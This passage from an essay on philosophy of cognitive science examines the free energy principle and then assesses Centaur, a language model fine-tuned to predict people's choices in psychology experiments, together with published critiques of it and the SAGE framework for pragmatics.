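Their case is better for active inference, which they describe as a theory of how real systems carry out the principle. A realist can believe a successful model of this kind without believing that the brain does algebra. But the evidence then supports that model, not the principle itself, which is close to what Andrews said.

Friston has since defended a bolder position in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a reply to Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. As Friston describes it, the book argues that the brain performs probabilistic inference only in an idealized description. Friston replies that the description is exact at a suitable scale. He argues that large groups of neurons behave exactly as if they were drawing inferences under a generative model, just as an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and needs to know about its craters only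 to land on it.

Van Es's objection still applies even if the equivalence is exact. Physicists can describe a planet's orbit exactly by comparing it with other paths the planet might have taken and showing that a quantity called the action is stationary for the real one, but the planet itself doesn't compare paths. An exact "as if" description gives scientists another correct way to describe the motion, but it isn't evidence that an additional process is taking place.

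### Whether a tool needs testing

Calling the free energy principle a tool is a good answer to anyone who thinks all work done with an untestable principle is worthless. People can use calculus to model fish, for example, without testing calculus first. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that critics were right about the principle itself, as Andrews openly does in proposing to "bite the bullet on vacuousness".

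If supporters concede that a failed model doesn't count against the mathematics, they can't count a successful one in its favour. They can't treat Parr's results as evidence for the principle if they would have blamed the opposite results on the construal. They also can't say that the principle explains how organisms stay alive, unless they mean a particular model that could turn out to be wrong.

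People can still judge the mathematics as they judge other tools, by whether it helps them do something. It might help researchers find good models they would otherwise have missed. One candidate is predictive coding, the theory that higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which send back only the errors. Friston notes that researchers can derive predictive coding from his equations by adding three approximations. But Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard had published a version of it in 1999, several years before Friston proposed the principle. The case for the tool would be more convincing if it led to a theory that nobody had thought of without it, and that made better predictions than its rivals about what brains or animals do.

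## Language models as models of human cognition

Centaur is a language model that makes precise predictions of people's choices in psychology experiments. Many of these predictions are good, although its makers didn't start from any theory of how people choose. The mathematics of the free energy principle, by contrast, makes no predictions until somebody uses it to build a model.

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on records of psychology experiments. Their long-term aim is a single theory of the mind. Psychologists usually have a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, covers how people choose between risky options but not how they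 learn or plan. Binz and colleagues think that a program able to predict behaviour in any experiment would be an important step towards a more unified theory.

### How Binz and colleagues trained Centaur

The records make up a dataset, Psych-101, covering 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment in English by hand, with one document for each person's session. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. Each document gives the instructions, then a few sentences for each tree. A typical entry describes a tree in the North garden that rates 4 for leafiness and 1 for branchiness. The person presses J to reject it and earns nothing, though planting it would have earned 50 points.

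During training, the program assigned a probability to each possible next word, including the key the person pressed, and an algorithm adjusted the program to make that key more probable. The algorithm did not adjust the program to predict any other text, such as the instructions or the trees.

Llama contains 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and Binz and colleagues left them all alone. At each layer, Llama multiplies its inputs **X** by a grid of numbers **W**. Binz and colleagues added a correction, so that the output became

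**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction. They trained only **L**₁ and **L**₂, which are long, thin grids just eight numbers across. If **W** has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while the two thin grids contain only 8,000 each. All the corrections together amount to 0.15 per cent of Llama's size, so Centaur owes nearly all of its English to Llama.

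### Predicting choices

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. A model's score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each used for the experiments it suited. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

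They also tried experiments that weren't in Psych-101. One was a new version of a Psych-101 experiment in which people choose between spaceships that fly to different planets, where they look for treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a slot machine to a game that has only two in Psych-101, and another used logic questions based on an American law school admission test. The table converts the average scores into the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice people made.

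| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

These are good results, though the comparison is a little unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but Binz and colleagues gave each model one group of settings for everybody. Centaur could still adjust to a person's habits, because the person's earlier choices were in the text. Its lead with three slot machines is also partly due to the weakness of the specialised model, which used settings from the two-machine game and did barely better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

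Some critics suspect that Centaur relies too much on those earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a program can predict many of them without using the task. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur sometimes beat the specialised models even when given only the choices, without the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this suspicion on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur did worse in every condition than with the original text. But it still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it had only the choices, and on all four in the other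 two conditions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. The text after the instruction to answer J still showed a person accepting some trees and rejecting others. A psychologist asked to predict that person's next choice would also ignore the instruction, since the person was obviously ignoring it. Centaur was trained to predict such people's choices, not to follow the instructions itself. The condition with only the choices is more troubling, because Centaur predicted them better than models of learning did, even though its input contained no information about what there was to learn.

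In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks don't refute the larger programme but do shift the burden of proof. Live Science also asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's study, but they had not responded by publication.

In a later and broader test, Oh and Gobet (2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*) trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments from which they removed information in stages. They compared each model's lead over guessing before and after information was removed. In a task with two options, guessing scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and lower scores are better, so a model that scores 0.44 has a lead of 0.25. If its score rises to 0.48, it has kept 84 per cent of its lead.

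That was in fact the average when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. Next, they kept the layout and the choices but replaced the details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". The models then did worse than guessing, and worse still when only the choices and a list of possible answers remained. So most of the models' success depended on information about what people had seen and what had happened to them, although Centaur can do without it in a few tasks. The drop probably exaggerates this dependence, because a model that merely lacked information should fall to the level of guessing, not below it. The odd wording must have misled the models as well.

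Some of the smaller models, with about 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. But on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen models did better than the best language model not trained on Psych-101. The evidence therefore supports using these models to predict people's choices in experiments like those in Psych-101, even if the user doesn't know how they work. For unfamiliar experiments, researchers should first check the predictions against the choices of some real people.

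### Standing in for participants

Before an expensive experiment, psychologists often run a small pilot study to see whether the design works. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur could replace the volunteers in these pilots and help researchers find the design with the largest effect or estimate how many participants they need. Simulating a participant is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because Centaur has to make every choice in the experiment, based on text that contains its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

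Namazova and colleagues explain why a model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but bad at simulating the person's behaviour. Suppose someone plays slot machine 1 for 55 rounds, realises that machine 2 has started paying better, and plays that for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time will be right 98 times out of 99. But a simulated player that starts on machine 1 and follows this rule will never switch, and the switch is the only thing the experiment was designed to study.

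Binz and colleagues did let Centaur play some games by itself. In one, the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines. They are told which machine to pick for the first four choices, and then get either one free choice or six. Someone with six choices left has more reason to try the less familiar machine, because they may be able to use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored about as much as they did. In the game with spaceships, its simulated players differed from one another in much the way real players do. Russ Poldrack, a psychologist who wasn't involved, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that no earlier model could do so many tasks in such a human way.

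Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results. In their version of the horizon task, people chose differently when they had six free choices than when they had one, but Centaur didn't show this difference. A psychologist who relied on Centaur for a pilot study might therefore abandon a good experiment. Centaur can match people's average number of points without showing this difference, but the result is harder to reconcile with what Binz and colleagues found about exploration. The two groups measured exploration differently, so somebody needs to run both analyses on the same simulated games.

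In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly when it played alone. The comparison was with a simulation based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule, not real players, though people and animals do generally switch within several rounds. Centaur also made many more mistakes than people in a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101.

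Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for more basic failures. They argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it didn't work as people do. Bowers had already made a similar complaint about programs that recognise pictures, as Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from the journal *Science*, reports that in the team's tests Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that the team could get it to respond in a millisecond.

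The failure with digits isn't surprising, because the digits remain in the text and the program can copy them. Researchers could avoid using Centaur to study the limits of memory, but a pilot study is most useful when they don't yet know what will happen, and they can't always tell beforehand whether a new experiment depends on something that Centaur lacks. Liu and Ding's misleading instruction also matters more here, because a researcher who wants to know how a change in the instructions would affect people needs simulated participants who respond to instructions.

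The English descriptions have a further problem. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for some signals and hold back for others, often under time pressure. Centaur gets only a written description of this. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) observe in *Not Even Wrong* that Binz and colleagues never gave the written version to people, so nobody knows whether people would respond to it as they did to the original. This would be fairly easy to test.

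Centaur doesn't yet seem adequate to replace pilot studies, except perhaps for small changes to experiments in its training data. To replace them, it would need to reproduce human behaviour from start to finish, but not in the way humans produce it. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, a program that biologists find extremely useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without imitating how they fold.

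Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, quotes Binz as calling the current model "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". Binz and many others have since assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people, including children and people from a wider range of cultures. They present it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Post-training is the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, so the finding in the title is a warning to researchers who use ordinary chatbots in place of volunteers.

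### Suggesting hypotheses

Binz and colleagues illustrate a scientific use of Centaur with a study in which people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, rate each product as good or bad. The original researchers had considered three strategies people might use: counting the good ratings, following the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently, or adding up the ratings with a fixed weight for each expert (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6).

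Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the good ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted better than the original three. It scored 181.7 on the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable parameters and on which lower is better. But Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices evidently had some pattern that this strategy didn't capture.

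To find the pattern, Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices where Centaur did best in comparison with the suggested rule. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend. A product's score became

σ × (expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings),

where the expert score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ can be anything from 0 to 1.

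Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. B wins by two to one if we count experts, but A wins by 1 to 0.75 if we add up their expert scores. The blended rule gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2 − 1.25σ, so A wins if σ is above 0.8. This rule had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and is easy to understand.

This technique, scientific regret minimisation, is a sensible use of a black box. Psychologists can't tell from a theory's failures alone whether the theory is wrong or people are being unpredictable. If someone chooses A at random 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect model will have an average error score of 0.50, so a theory that scores 0.56 has very little left to explain. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, and Oh and Gobet think estimating it is the best use for models like Centaur. The estimate needs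 care, because some of what a black box predicts may be a habit of alternating between keys, which a theory of how people judge products needn't explain.

The hypothesis still needs separate testing. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than weighing all the ratings. But their blended rule can be written as a weighted sum. If σ is 0.9, the experts' weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. Someone who weighed every rating with these weights, trusting the best expert much more than the others, would make the same choices. The results are evidence against the original weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but we can't tell from them which process people used. A psychologist could also have found the new rule without Centaur, by letting the four weights vary.

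Centaur should be more helpful where there is no such obvious way to improve a theory. Researchers can instead ask a language model to propose theories directly. Oh and Gobet describe a system called GeCCo that writes cognitive models as computer code, without any extra training. Its models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade ones. In either case, the source of a hypothesis doesn't matter much, because people can test a good idea from a program they don't understand just as they would test one from a colleague.

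### Explaining how people think

The title of Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* contains two claims about Centaur. The second is easier to defend, because Centaur can help researchers find explanations without thinking as people do. To claim that it thinks like us, researchers would have to know how it works. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as a mechanical clock, to the second, with nothing similar inside.

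In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a program's answers with a theory about people because the program and people give the same answers. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, as when aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Da Pelo and colleagues propose judging such explanations with a framework, LAPITHS, which considers how many tasks a system can do, how well its performance matches people's, and how far its builders tried to copy the structure of the mind and not merely its results. Centaur does well on the first two. But its makers trained it to match people's choices, so the match is unsurprising and gives little reason to think that Centaur reaches those choices in the same way people do.

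To support this, Da Pelo and colleagues used the game with the spaceships, known as the two-step task. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet but occasionally to the other. Suppose a player takes the first spaceship, lands on the planet it rarely visits, and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same spaceship again. One who thinks about how the game works will take the second, which is more likely to reach that planet. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task to consult, without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant.

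Binz and colleagues also found, using scans of 94 people playing this game, that they could predict brain activity better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. With scans of five people reading sentences, the advantage was tiny. Da Pelo and colleagues found similarly high agreement using models without the special training. Such agreement is weak evidence that a model works like the brain, because a part of a program that tracks whether the last choice won treasure will vary along with any part of the brain that does the same, however differently the two work.

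Given this evidence, Centaur's reported successes would be unsurprising even if it worked differently from people, though the evidence doesn't show that it does. We can also learn little from the comparison about how many quite different mechanisms could do as well, because the other systems were language models too.

Orr and colleagues object more generally that a theory of the mind should rule things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But if Binz and colleagues had trained Llama on invented data with these patterns, it would probably have learned them just as readily. This is a fair criticism of the training method, which no experiment could refute, but it is less fair to Centaur itself. Once trained, Centaur gives definite probabilities, and people can prove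 it wrong, as Bowers did with the digits.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares what Centaur does to continuing a story about somebody who took part in an experiment, rather than taking part in it. A good novelist might predict what a frightened character will do next without being frightened, but would need to know a lot about fear. Similarly, Centaur may contain something of interest to psychologists, but they can't treat its way of predicting a person's choices as that person's way of choosing.

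Biologists can explain the cicadas' timing without a mechanism, but only because they know what the insects gain from it. Centaur explains people's choices neither by a mechanism nor by what people gain from them. It can produce the right output without showing how people arrive at it, just as Voutilainen's parser labels the grammar of a sentence without modelling how readers understand it.

To explain human behaviour rather than only predict it, researchers therefore have to examine the program's inner workings and connect particular calculations in it with particular processes in the mind or brain. Binz and colleagues hope to look inside Centaur for ideas about how people represent what they know. Suppose researchers found activity in Centaur that seemed to encode how surprising the last reward was. They could increase that activity artificially and see whether Centaur's next choice changed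 as a theory of learning predicts. If it did, they would have learned something about Centaur, but they would still need separate evidence that people do the same, perhaps from brain recordings or from people's behaviour in a new task.

The choice of task matters too. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) cite work by the psychologist Anne Collins on how people learn the right response to each of several pictures. With two or three pictures, gradual learning from reward can look the same as a mixture of short-term memory and simple association, but with a few more pictures the two look different. Data from simple laboratory tasks may fit several mechanisms equally well, and a language model trained on more of the same data won't help choose between them. Carvalho and Lampinen prefer models that researchers build from a theory, though they accept that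 black boxes like Centaur may be useful for designing experiments.

### A language model as one part

Researchers can also write the theory themselves and use a language model only for the part they can't write. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) does this for pragmatics, the study of how people mean and understand more than their words literally express. Theories in this field depend on alternatives, the things a speaker could have said instead. If someone says "some of the guests left", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, because the speaker could have said "all". Modellers have mostly had to list the alternatives by hand, which works for a few test sentences but not for ordinary conversation.

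In the SAGE framework, a language model proposes the alternatives, another component, often also a language model, evaluates them, and ordinary rules then select one. The first example is describing an object so that a listener can pick it out. Suppose the object is a small red mug beside a large red mug and a small blue one. The program scores a description by the share of the other objects it rules out. "The mug" rules out neither and scores 0. "The red mug" rules out the blue one and scores ½. The program keeps the best description so far and prompts the language model to add a detail. "The small red mug" rules out both and scores 1, so the program stops. If no description scores 1 after five rounds, the program uses the best one it has.

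The language model may be as opaque as Centaur, but its role is much smaller. The loop contains the theory, and researchers can test the loop by removing it. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this and also compared the program with a language model alone. If people build descriptions in rounds, they should take longer to start speaking when they need more rounds, and experiments could contradict this prediction.

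Their other two examples concern how listeners interpret unusual phrasing and indirect answers. The programs were often more accurate than simpler methods, but sometimes they gave accurate results even though a component wasn't working properly. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, but as evaluators they were better at intuitive judgements than at judging the more technical quantities in the theories. Someone who looked only at the final answers could have missed this weakness, just as the council in the flood example could have missed two errors that cancelled out.

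SAGE doesn't yet explain how people speak. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose its method of describing objects because it is simple, and they don't consider it a strong candidate for what people do. They also leave open whether models of this kind can ever explain human language use. To do so, the programs would need a list of alternatives like the one that comes to people's minds. Researchers can check this by asking people what else the speaker might have said and comparing their answers with the program's list. If the lists match, how the language model produced its list doesn't matter much, unless the researchers also want to explain why those alternatives come to mind.
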